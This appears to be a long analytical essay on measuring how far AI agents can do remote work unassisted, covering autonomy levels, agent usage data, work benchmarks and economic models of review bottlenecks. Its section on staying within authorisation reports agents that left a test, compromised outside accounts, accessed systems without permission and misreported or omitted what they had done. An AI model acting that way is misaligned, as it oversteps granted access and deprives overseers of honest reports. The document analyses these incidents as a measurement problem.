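The contractor standard can allow a lot of help at the start. Suppose somebody spends 100 hours, at $80 an hour, connecting an AI to the manufacturer's bank and explaining its accounts. That costs $8,000, or five months of the bookkeeper's pay for the monthly close. The AI meets the standard from then on if it needs only the two hours of review that she needed, but not if somebody has to redo the setup every few months.

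Contractors' work also changes as AI improves. Firms have little reason to hire a freelancer for a job that a chatbot can finish in one go, so the jobs still on offer tend to be those that chatbots fail at. An AI that could have done most of the freelance work of 2022 might replace few of the contractors working now. This standard therefore needs a list of jobs from a fixed date, like the one the forecasters used for their 99%.

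### A scale of user involvement

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that firms build for themselves, traces the practice back to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025), each named after the user's role. The table applies these five levels to the monthly close. The last column is a judgment, because none of the definitions mentions them.

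| User's role | The monthly close at this level | Definitions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The finance manager closes the books, and the AI helps when she asks | The 1997 definition, at a minimum |
| 2. Collaborator | She and the AI divide the work, and she can take over its share at any time | OpenAI's research intern, when people have to step in |
| 3. Consultant | The AI runs the close and asks for her advice and preferences | Altman's co-worker; Anthropic's former entry-level researcher |
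| 4. Approver | The AI contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a payment signed off | Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker; Amodei's powerful AI |
| 5. Observer | She can read a log of what the AI does and switch it off, but can't give it instructions | "Unaided machines"; Manifold's market on all remote jobs |

The Charter's "highly autonomous systems" and Suleyman's fully automated tasks could both belong at level 4 or 5. A human contractor works at levels 3 and 4, asking questions at first and later mostly seeking approval. No ordinary job is at level 5, because a manager who could only watch or dismiss a bookkeeper would not be managing them.

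Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from both capability and "agency", which is roughly what an agent can do with its tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. One that can use the whole computer but checks with its user before each important step has low autonomy and high agency. An employer controls both, and can let an AI bookkeeper work on the ledger unsupervised without giving it access to the bank account.

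The boundary between levels 4 and 5 depends on the user's behavior as well as the agent's. If the finance manager approves 60 payments on a Friday afternoon without opening an invoice, she is in practice an observer rather than an approver. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4. They also criticize safety policies, including Anthropic's, that set thresholds by what an AI can do autonomously. An agent that needs one click of approval to finish a dangerous task is about as risky as one that needs none.

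One proposed way to measure autonomy is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, a person gives it the help typical of level 4, then level 3 and so on, until it reaches the required rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level, so the rating depends on how many failures an employer will accept. Suppose an AI closes the books acceptably in 60% of months alone, in 80% when somebody supplies passwords and approvals, and in 93% when it can also ask for advice. A firm that needed 75% would rate it at level 4, while one that needed 11 months in 12 would rate it at level 3.

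### How long agents run before somebody steps in

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, repeats a 2025 judgment that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. Data from companies that sell agents suggest that most agents are far from full autonomy.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to about 45 minutes in the three months to early January 2026. These times are how long the model worked, whereas METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take humans.

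The longest runs grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that its models could handle more independence than users were giving them. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses a software vendor's data on Claude Code, the median run lasted one minute, and one in a thousand lasted 94 minutes or more. The longest runs in that data did jump when Claude Opus 4.7 came out, rising above 150 minutes, but they then settled at around 90, within the range of the previous model.

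A long run may also involve little independent work. In a small sample, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated software process to finish, and another that checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing.

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of its runs compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary, as a manager might with an employee after the first few months. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be setting harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

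Claude also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason it stops, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. Some of these questions are probably unnecessary, but the data can't distinguish them from the sensible ones. Another 11% of stops are to get approval before acting, and about 12% are to request missing credentials or access. A more capable model would still need that access, but an employer could prevent many of these stops by arranging it in advance, as it would for a new hire.

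A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This resembles the division between a manager and a junior employee, except that users give instructions much more often than a manager usually would, because the average instruction sets off only about ten actions.

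The user's knowledge matters too. Sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task met Anthropic's strictest test of success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better. The researchers would rate someone an expert if, for example, she was an accountant who had never used Python but told Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation program must follow and noticed the unusual month-end case it got wrong. But a manufacturer that had replaced its only bookkeeper might have nobody left who could specify those rules or catch that error.

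OpenAI's figures show more use of agents, particularly among its own staff. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had the company's Codex agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Nearly 29% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of users never ran more than one at a time.

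These totals don't measure how long any agent worked alone, since a person could have been answering its questions every few minutes. OpenAI also reported that in May 2026 more than 70% of users asked Codex to do at least one task that would take a person over an hour. That shows what people are willing to delegate, which may be more than the agent can finish without help.

Employees also start work without being asked, as when a bookkeeper begins closing the books because the month has ended. *AgentLogs* (2026) found that people started most sessions of GitHub's Copilot agent by mentioning it in a comment, assigning it a problem or typing a request. Failed software checks and automatic alerts started only about 2%, and scheduled runs were among the rarest triggers. Another 11% came through other programs, some of which may have acted automatically.

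People also change much of what agents produce. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the saved version of the project. Developers rarely specify a whole task at the start, preferring to refine it as they go. On Feng's scale, most of this makes the user an operator or a collaborator, though some users act as consultants or approvers.

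Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from programming, where people can run the code to see if it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in finance may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust. Only 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, whereas a bookkeeper who chases suppliers for invoices takes such actions all month.

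### Staying within what one was authorised to do

Employers expect a human contractor not to break into a locked filing cabinet. The definitions of AGI don't mention respecting such limits, and an AI that ignored them could even seem to fit the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" well.

The omission became a practical problem in 2026. OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without permission. In another case, an experimental model accessed an Australian health database.

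When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it presented the problem as much improved. The Hugging Face incident had prompted it to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and that Astra never did.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. In some tests it also did not accurately report what it had done. But it was better than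 its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

There is a good argument that respecting limits is part of competence. The finance manager who asks for the accounts to be closed also wants the second-signature rule followed, even if she doesn't repeat it. An AI that pays a $12,000 invoice on its own has misunderstood the task, even if the supplier is real and the sum is correct. Working out which limits apply takes the same understanding of people's intentions as interpreting "leave the Harris invoice until next month". OpenAI took this view when it described Astra's restraint as a reason for users to trust its judgment. On this argument, the definitions don't need a separate condition about respecting limits, because closing the accounts by breaking the rules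 wouldn't count as acceptable work.

GPT-6.1 Astra became more capable and less obedient at the same time, which suggests that greater competence doesn't guarantee obedience. Similarly, a bookkeeper who steals from her employer may be excellent at bookkeeping, and the firm dismisses her for dishonesty. An AI that doesn't notice a limit lacks competence, but if it notices the limit and ignores it, the problem is something other than competence. Misunderstanding an instruction also doesn't explain why a model would give an inaccurate account of its actions afterwards.

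If obedience were part of the definition, a safety threshold like Anthropic's old one would also miss an AI that could do all of a junior researcher's work but regularly exceeded its permissions. The threshold was meant to catch such an AI, because Anthropic worried about models with unintended goals. For safety policies, a definition should count what an AI can do, whether or not it stays within its permissions.

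Employers have to require that an AI respect limits, and a single success rate isn't enough to measure whether it does. Suppose one AI finishes 95 of 100 monthly closes, but in five of those it uses the finance manager's login without asking. Another finishes 88 and stops to ask for help with the other 12. Even if the five violations count as failures, the first AI scores higher, 90 to 88. But if each question takes the manager 15 minutes, the 12 questions cost $240 in total, and a single misuse of her login could cost far more. Most firms would want the second AI, so they would need to know how often an agent oversteps as well as how often it succeeds.

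Supervisors would also need honest reports from the AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The company had resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to the article. The blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A finance manager who relies on such a report might approve the accounts without learning that the AI never managed to open the December bank statement.

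## What tests on real remote work show

Researchers who test AI on office work ignore what the AI claims to have done and have people, or sometimes another AI, examine what it produced. The tests differ in how much context they give the AI and in what the examiner has to decide, and these differences can affect scores more than the choice of model does. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 71% on one well-known test and 2.5% on another.

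### Complete freelance projects

The lower score comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built with the data company Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 complete projects, ranging from architecture and product design to video games and data analysis. They recruited 358 freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Every project comes with a brief, the files needed to do it and the professional's finished work. The average project had taken the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few large jobs raise these averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

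The human baseline is the professional's finished work, which probably overstates how well professionals usually do. Freelancers presumably sold the researchers samples of jobs that had gone well. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes disappoint the client too, and the index doesn't adjust for that, so professionals themselves might score less than 100%.

The agents get no help. In the original tests, they were told to read the brief, produce the deliverables and ask no questions. Three trained evaluators then compare the result with the professional's work and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief as well as that work does and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. They forgive small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

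When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991 (1.2%), so it succeeded mainly at cheap jobs. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, and some deliverables had several of these faults. Agents handed in 8-second videos when the client wanted 8 minutes, and a house would look different from one 3D view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and other images, report writing, and code for interactive charts.

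Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By late October, the leaderboard at Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, had Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83%, a difference of one project out of 240. Both scores are far below the 80% that Manifold's traders expected in 2027.

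Some of the rise is due to a better test set-up. The early tests had a one-hour limit, whereas the July tests allowed up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. In the July tests, a second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. Since the models and the set-up changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

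The new set-up also costs more. An attempt cost $2.34 on average in the original tests, but Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each successful project would have cost about $950, more than the freelancers' average of $633. Most attempts used less, so the real figure was lower, but that figure leaves out what a client would spend on finding the failures. The Center for AI Safety also showed Fable 5's work on a ring design, an animated advertisement and a floor plan, and said that none of the three would pass as finished work.

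### Single deliverables from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more occupations with smaller tasks. It includes the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output and, within each, the occupations with the highest total earnings where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the published results come from a subset of 220. A typical task takes a professional most of a working day. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a customer quote from a price list and the relevant international standards.

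Experts in the same occupation then see, without labels, the AI's work and a professional's, and choose the better one or call it a tie. At launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. An AI as good as the professionals, with the same share of ties, would have scored 57%. The experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work more than twice as often as the professional's.

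Later scores are harder to compare. In November, thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra use an internal second version of the test.

GDPval also shows how much checking reduces the time a capable AI saves. GPT-5 finished the tasks in about 4.5 minutes on average, roughly 90 times as fast as the professionals, who averaged 404 minutes. But an expert took 109 minutes to review each result. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the expert would redo the task from scratch whenever the AI's version was not good enough, which happened 61% of the time with GPT-5. The total is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Even if GPT-5 had succeeded every time, reviewing every result would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times, so a firm could get near 90 times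 only by skipping the review.

### Workplaces that the AI has to search

Real office work involves finding information, and neither of these tests requires much searching. APEX-Agents, from the recruiting company Mercor, has tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours. The AI has to find what it needs in a file system full of material from unrelated projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%.

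The site for *GDPx*, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and AI research. The firm's Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in early November that the best model scored just 12%. In one finance exercise, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the AI joins a mock deal to buy 62% of a snack company for $880 million and has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law.

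AI could still be useful for ordinary accounts despite those zeros, because the fields have fewer than 20 tasks each on average and SemiAnalysis chose work at the frontier of what models can do. Some models also lost marks in cybersecurity and biology because their safety filters intervened, so their scores partly reflect what the developers allow rather than what the models can do. Three weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering.

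| Test | Context the AI receives | How the work is judged | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Full instructions and only the files it needs | Experts choose between it and a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Full instructions, plus many irrelevant files | An AI checks it against a list of required facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and only the files it needs | People decide whether a reasonable client would accept it | 21.25% (October 2026) |
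| GDPx | A simulated workplace to search | Pass or fail, over three attempts | 12% (early November 2026) |

### Why the same model scores so differently

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists automation rates of 1.67% for GPT-5 and 2.5% for GPT-5.2. On GDPval, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% and GPT-5.2 scored 71%. GPT-5.2 used a higher reasoning setting on GDPval, and more reasoning improves GDPval scores, but nothing in the results suggests that it could explain the gap of nearly 70 points between GPT-5.2's two scores.

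GDPval measures preference, while the index measures acceptance. This difference should make the index easier, because a client can accept work without thinking it the best available. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common was "acceptable but subpar". If the other 71% of GPT-5's losing work was usable, about 82% of all its GDPval work would have been acceptable. The index is slightly stricter than that, since the work must also satisfy the brief as well as the professional's did. Still, GDPval scores would be far higher than index scores even if both tests used the same standard.

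Disagreement between judges raises low scores on GDPval. Two experts agreed on the winner 71% of the time. If each independently made an error in about 18% of comparisons, they would agree about that often, and an AI whose work was always worse would still win about 18% of the time. Such errors could explain a weak model's respectable score on GDPval, but not GPT-5.2's score of 71%. On the index, where most failures are glaring, the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

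Vague instructions don't fully explain the gap either. Brand and Burnham point out that both tests supply everything the AI needs and that neither allows discussion. Specification does matter, since GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. This helps explain why models do so much worse on GDPx than on GDPval. It may also explain Opus 4.6's 30% on APEX-Agents, where tasks are short and usually need only a written answer, although those tasks were also deliberately made hard for AI. But index projects come with complete briefs, and GPT-5.2 still failed nearly all of them.

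Task length doesn't explain the difference in results either, although an average project on the index takes a person about four times as long as a GDPval task. On GDPval, models won most often at tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. On the index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took professionals longer, and if anything rose slightly, so time horizons are a poor way to describe performance on it. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

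A project can be hard because it has many parts, and one bad part can make the whole project fail. The evaluators were told to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. The median GDPval task, by contrast, asks for a single file. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows how much one flaw can matter. GPT-6 Astra's average score there is 73.1%, but it passes only 42.6% of the tasks. If the average score gives partial credit, as it appears to, Astra does most of the work on many tasks that it fails.

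File formats seem to matter more than any of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that models, surprisingly, did worst on GDPval's plain-text tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the plain-text comparisons, 45% of those with spreadsheets and 48% of those with slides. The text tasks also came from different occupations, which may account for some of the difference. The index's tasks call for other kinds of files, such as 3D models, engineering drawings and animation. Popular programs like Photoshop did not run on the agents' computers, so the agents had to use substitutes.

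Mazeika and colleagues also left content writing and related categories out of the index because AIs could already solve many of those projects. If they had added 60 writing projects and GPT-5 had passed all of them, it would have passed 64 of 300 projects (21%) instead of 4 of 240 (1.7%). GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, so the two tests come close to sampling opposite ends of what models can do.

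Agents' failure to check their own work explains some of the remaining gap. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check and fix their work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. GDPval gives a rough estimate of how much checking helps. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. GPT-5's win rate rose by only 5 percentage points, and the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

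Checking the work doesn't help much if the AI can't tell when it is poor. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index that would have accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. So about two-thirds or more of the projects the judge accepted were ones that people had rejected. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which a judge would notice only by opening the model.

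The gap therefore seems to come mainly from the kind of work tested, and to be widened by projects in which every part has to be right and by agents' inability to see what is wrong with a drawing. A more direct test would be to have the index's evaluators grade GDPval's deliverables by the index's standard.

### What the tests leave out

All of these tests end when the AI hands in its work, and even the largest projects on the index are isolated jobs. If the manufacturer's monthly close were one of these projects, the agent would receive the bank statement, the ledger and every invoice, and return a finished set of accounts. It would not have to discover that an invoice was missing, chase the supplier or remember in March what it had agreed in January. A bookkeeper who spends 40 hours on each close does 480 hours of this work a year, and in later months she relies on what she learned in earlier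 ones.

The tests also largely leave out coworkers and clients. Mazeika et al. excluded work that requires a team or conversation with the client, and Patwardhan et al. excluded tasks that involve communication between people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Instructions also stay fixed throughout each task. In a real job, a finance manager might decide halfway through the month to treat a big repair as an investment, and the AI would then have to work out which of its finished entries were now wrong.

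Some tests measure only one of these abilities. HiL-Bench, also on the Scale Labs site, tests whether an agent notices that information is missing and asks a well-aimed question. In October, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with about 80%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. An agent that fails to notice missing information in a third of cases would sometimes guess what to do with the Harris invoice.

### What a perfect score would establish

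A near-perfect score on GDPval would support Suleyman's forecast of human-level performance on professional tasks and, for a good deal of digital work, the words "outperform humans" in OpenAI's Charter. It would not support the Charter's "highly autonomous" or Suleyman's claim about full automation, because people have already defined each task and gathered the files for it. Brand and Burnham expect that an AI that saturated these tests would change office jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more of their time delegating and checking. Such an AI would still be an assistant whose work people check, even if its work were better than theirs.

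A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would be evidence that an AI met the contractor standard. An agent that could finish every project from its brief, without asking questions, would be more independent than many freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have general abilities that carried over to new jobs, whereas calculators could not do the jobs that human calculators moved on to. That would be a good answer to Brynjolfsson's story of Daedalus, but it applies only to an AI that can do all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out, so the score would not show that 99% of remote jobs were automatable.

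GDPx comes closest to testing the onboarding in Aschenbrenner's definition, since the AI has to work out the background from a firm's own files. It also includes tasks in AI research, so a very high score would be evidence about whether a model could replace Anthropic's entry-level researcher. But the default time limit is eight hours, and Anthropic's doubts were about whether its models could work coherently for several weeks. To test for a drop-in worker in the usual sense, researchers would have to keep an AI in one job for months, change its instructions along the way, and compare the hours its manager spent on it with the hours she would spend on a new employee.

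## Whether economic impact waits for unassisted AI

Nobody has run a months-long trial of that kind, but firms already spend billions of dollars on AI that would probably fail it. So AI could have large economic effects before anyone builds a drop-in worker. There is still a serious argument that most of the effects have to wait until people no longer need to check AI's work. A finance manager can read only so many accounts in a day. As long as a person has to check everything an AI produces, a firm can use only as much AI as its staff can review, however cheap the AI becomes. Without that requirement, the main limit is the supply of computers.

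### What automating remote work could be worth

Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI, estimated how much the US economy would grow if AI automated remote work and nothing else. To measure how much remote work there is, he used O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. He had GPT-4o label each task as one people can do remotely or must do in person, and he checked a small random sample himself. About 34% of the tasks were remote. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, or 18% when he counted only the top three.

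An earlier and better-known study, by the economists Dingel and Neiman, found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay 46% of wages, the figure Erdil used. Dingel and Neiman ruled out jobs based on survey answers, for example if most people in the job worked outdoors every day. Barnett suspects the two results differ because Dingel and Neiman were estimating what people could do at home in a pandemic, when everyone accepts lower standards.

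The gap between 34% of tasks and 13% of occupations means that a lot of remote work is done by people who also have to work in person, such as site engineers who write reports and nurses who update records. An AI that can only take over whole remote jobs could not do that work unless employers split the jobs up, whereas an assistant could help with it immediately.

To get from tasks to output, Barnett used a standard formula for an economy that combines two kinds of work:

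Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is technology, R is the amount of remote work, and N is the amount of non-remote work. The share of remote work, α, is 0.34. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

If σ is below 1, the scarce kind of work limits output. The manufacturer could get a hundred times as much bookkeeping and still not make one more part, because its machinists are already busy all day. If σ is above 1, firms can replace much of the scarce kind with the plentiful kind, as when a clinic replaces some visits with video calls. Barnett illustrates the difference with farming, which became far more productive and shrank to 1–2% of the US economy, and textiles, which became one of industrial Britain's main industries when machines made cloth cheap.

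Barnett ran the formula with elasticities of 0.5, which he considered very pessimistic, and 10. In both cases AI increased the amount of remote work by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and half of the displaced remote workers moved into non-remote work. US output roughly doubled in the pessimistic case and grew more than tenfold in the optimistic one. Over a decade, that would mean annual growth of more than 7% in the pessimistic case and more than 25% in the optimistic one, which he thought more likely.

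In the pessimistic case, a large part of the gain comes from workers changing jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited remote work multiplies output by only 1/0.66, or about 1.5. Moving half of the remote workers into in-person jobs gives the economy about a quarter more in-person work, which raises the multiple to 1.9.

Barnett's scenarios need tens of billions of digital workers. He calculated that ten billion could run on the equivalent of 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the world might have that much computing power in the early 2030s. But the world would not have enough people to check the work. If ten billion AIs ran around the clock, and a person spent ten minutes checking every eight hours of work, the checking would occupy about 625 million people full time, several times the US workforce. His scenarios therefore depend on AI that works mostly unsupervised.

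### How good the evidence for easy substitution is

Whether the increase is twofold or tenfold depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly. Barnett's main evidence comes from the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, and output fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He argued that output would have fallen much further if in-person work were hard to replace, and that much of the drop came from millions of people stopping work altogether. When he fitted the formula to US data, he got an elasticity of 12.9, which he said should be taken with "a huge grain of salt".

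He raised two problems with this evidence himself. Official statistics may have missed a decline in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video. And perhaps many tasks done in offices could always have been done remotely, in which case the pandemic is evidence that the remote share is large but weak evidence about substitution. Barnett replied that a larger remote share would also make automation very valuable, so the distinction hardly matters. He is right about the value, but the distinction still affects the size of the gain. If 60% of work were remote but the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited remote work would multiply output by 2.5, which is a huge effect but far less than a tenfold increase.

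A more basic problem is that the pandemic mostly changed where people worked. A bookkeeper who took her laptop home kept the same books, and her employer had about as many machinists per bookkeeper as before. The elasticity describes what happens when one kind of work becomes far more plentiful than the other, which barely happened in 2020. Even a good estimate from a small change in the mix might not hold for a hundredfold change, because the formula's constant elasticity is only an assumption.

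Barnett's second source was research on how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3, but that journals had favoured low estimates and the true value was probably closer to 4. Skilled and unskilled work is a reasonable but loose stand-in for remote and in-person work, since surgeons and teachers are skilled but do much of their work in person. His pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, which are poor substitutes because people can't live without food.

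### What checking would cost

Barnett's formula doesn't include checking, but we can use it to estimate how much checking would reduce the economic gain if we cap the remote work AI can add. The calculation below is ours, not his. We assume that checked AI can raise the amount of remote work only to ten times today's level, because people run out of time to review it, while unassisted AI can raise it to a hundred times. We also assume that the remote share is 0.34 and that nobody changes jobs.

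| Elasticity of substitution | Output with checked AI (today = 1) | Output with unassisted AI (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 26 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, checked AI delivers almost the whole gain. Making it unassisted increases remote work another tenfold but adds only 5% to output, because the economy already has more remote work than it can use. At an elasticity of 10, checked AI delivers less than a tenth of the gain. Using Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages as the remote share gives higher figures with the same pattern. Output is then 1.71 times its current level with checked AI and 1.84 times with unassisted AI at the low elasticity, and 4.9 and 43 times at the high one.

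Anyone who thinks economic impact must wait for unassisted AI therefore has to believe that remote work can replace in-person work fairly easily. Even then, the smallest figure in the first column is a 44% rise in output, which would take about 13 years in an economy that doubles every 25 years. In this model, checked AI could transform the economy at any of these elasticities, and unassisted AI might then transform it several times over.

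The tenfold limit is a guess and may be too high. Experts took so long to review AI work on GDPval that AI could have sped them up by at most 3.6 times, even if it had never failed. With that limit, output would rise to 1.33 times today's level at an elasticity of 0.5, and to 1.85 times at an elasticity of 10. Better checking tools would raise the limit, as would checking only a sample of the work.

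The table also leaves out the time of the people who do the checking. Remote workers who spend their days reviewing AI output can't become machinists or nurses. When elasticity is low, the economy is short of in-person work, so this could be the biggest drawback of checking. If unassisted AI frees half of the remote workers for in-person jobs, as in Barnett's scenarios, and checked AI frees none, then at an elasticity of 0.5 output would be 1.89 times today's level with unassisted AI and 1.44 times with checked AI, a much bigger difference than the one in the table. The difference would be smaller if some reviewers could be spared, and much of it depends on whether workers such as a 50-year-old bookkeeper can and will retrain for factory work.

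If employers won't split jobs up, a drop-in worker can take over only the occupations whose main tasks are all remote. Assume these account for 13% of all work, a rough figure because it ignores how many people are in each occupation. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in that work would multiply output by 1.15, which is less than the gain from an assistant that did ten times as much of the remote work in every job. At an elasticity of 10, the drop-in worker would multiply output by 11.6 and the assistant by 3.8.

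### Code that waits for a reviewer

Firms have used AI most in programming, which offers direct evidence on whether human work limits the gains from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI already.

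The first generation of tools completes code as the developer types, the second edits code with the developer, and the third completes assigned tasks alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests (changes submitted for others to review), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out only 1.3 times as many releases.

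Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink at each step because people still have to do the later steps. Even when an agent works alone, somebody must review its pull request before it joins the project. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. In a simplified process where writing code and all the later human work each account for half of the total, that elasticity means unlimited free code would raise output by only 26%. If writing code accounted for 90% of the total, output would still only a little more than double.

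This elasticity measures how well AI-written code replaces human effort later in the same project, nearly all of which people can do remotely, while the one in Barnett's model measures how well remote work replaces in-person work. Both could matter. A low elasticity inside software projects would explain why checking limits how much useful remote work AI adds, and Barnett's elasticity would then determine how much that limit costs the economy.

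A firm could easily miss the bottleneck because of what it counts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer and put no limit on spending on AI tools. According to the figures from GitHub, developers could more than double the pull requests they submitted and still release only 30% more software.

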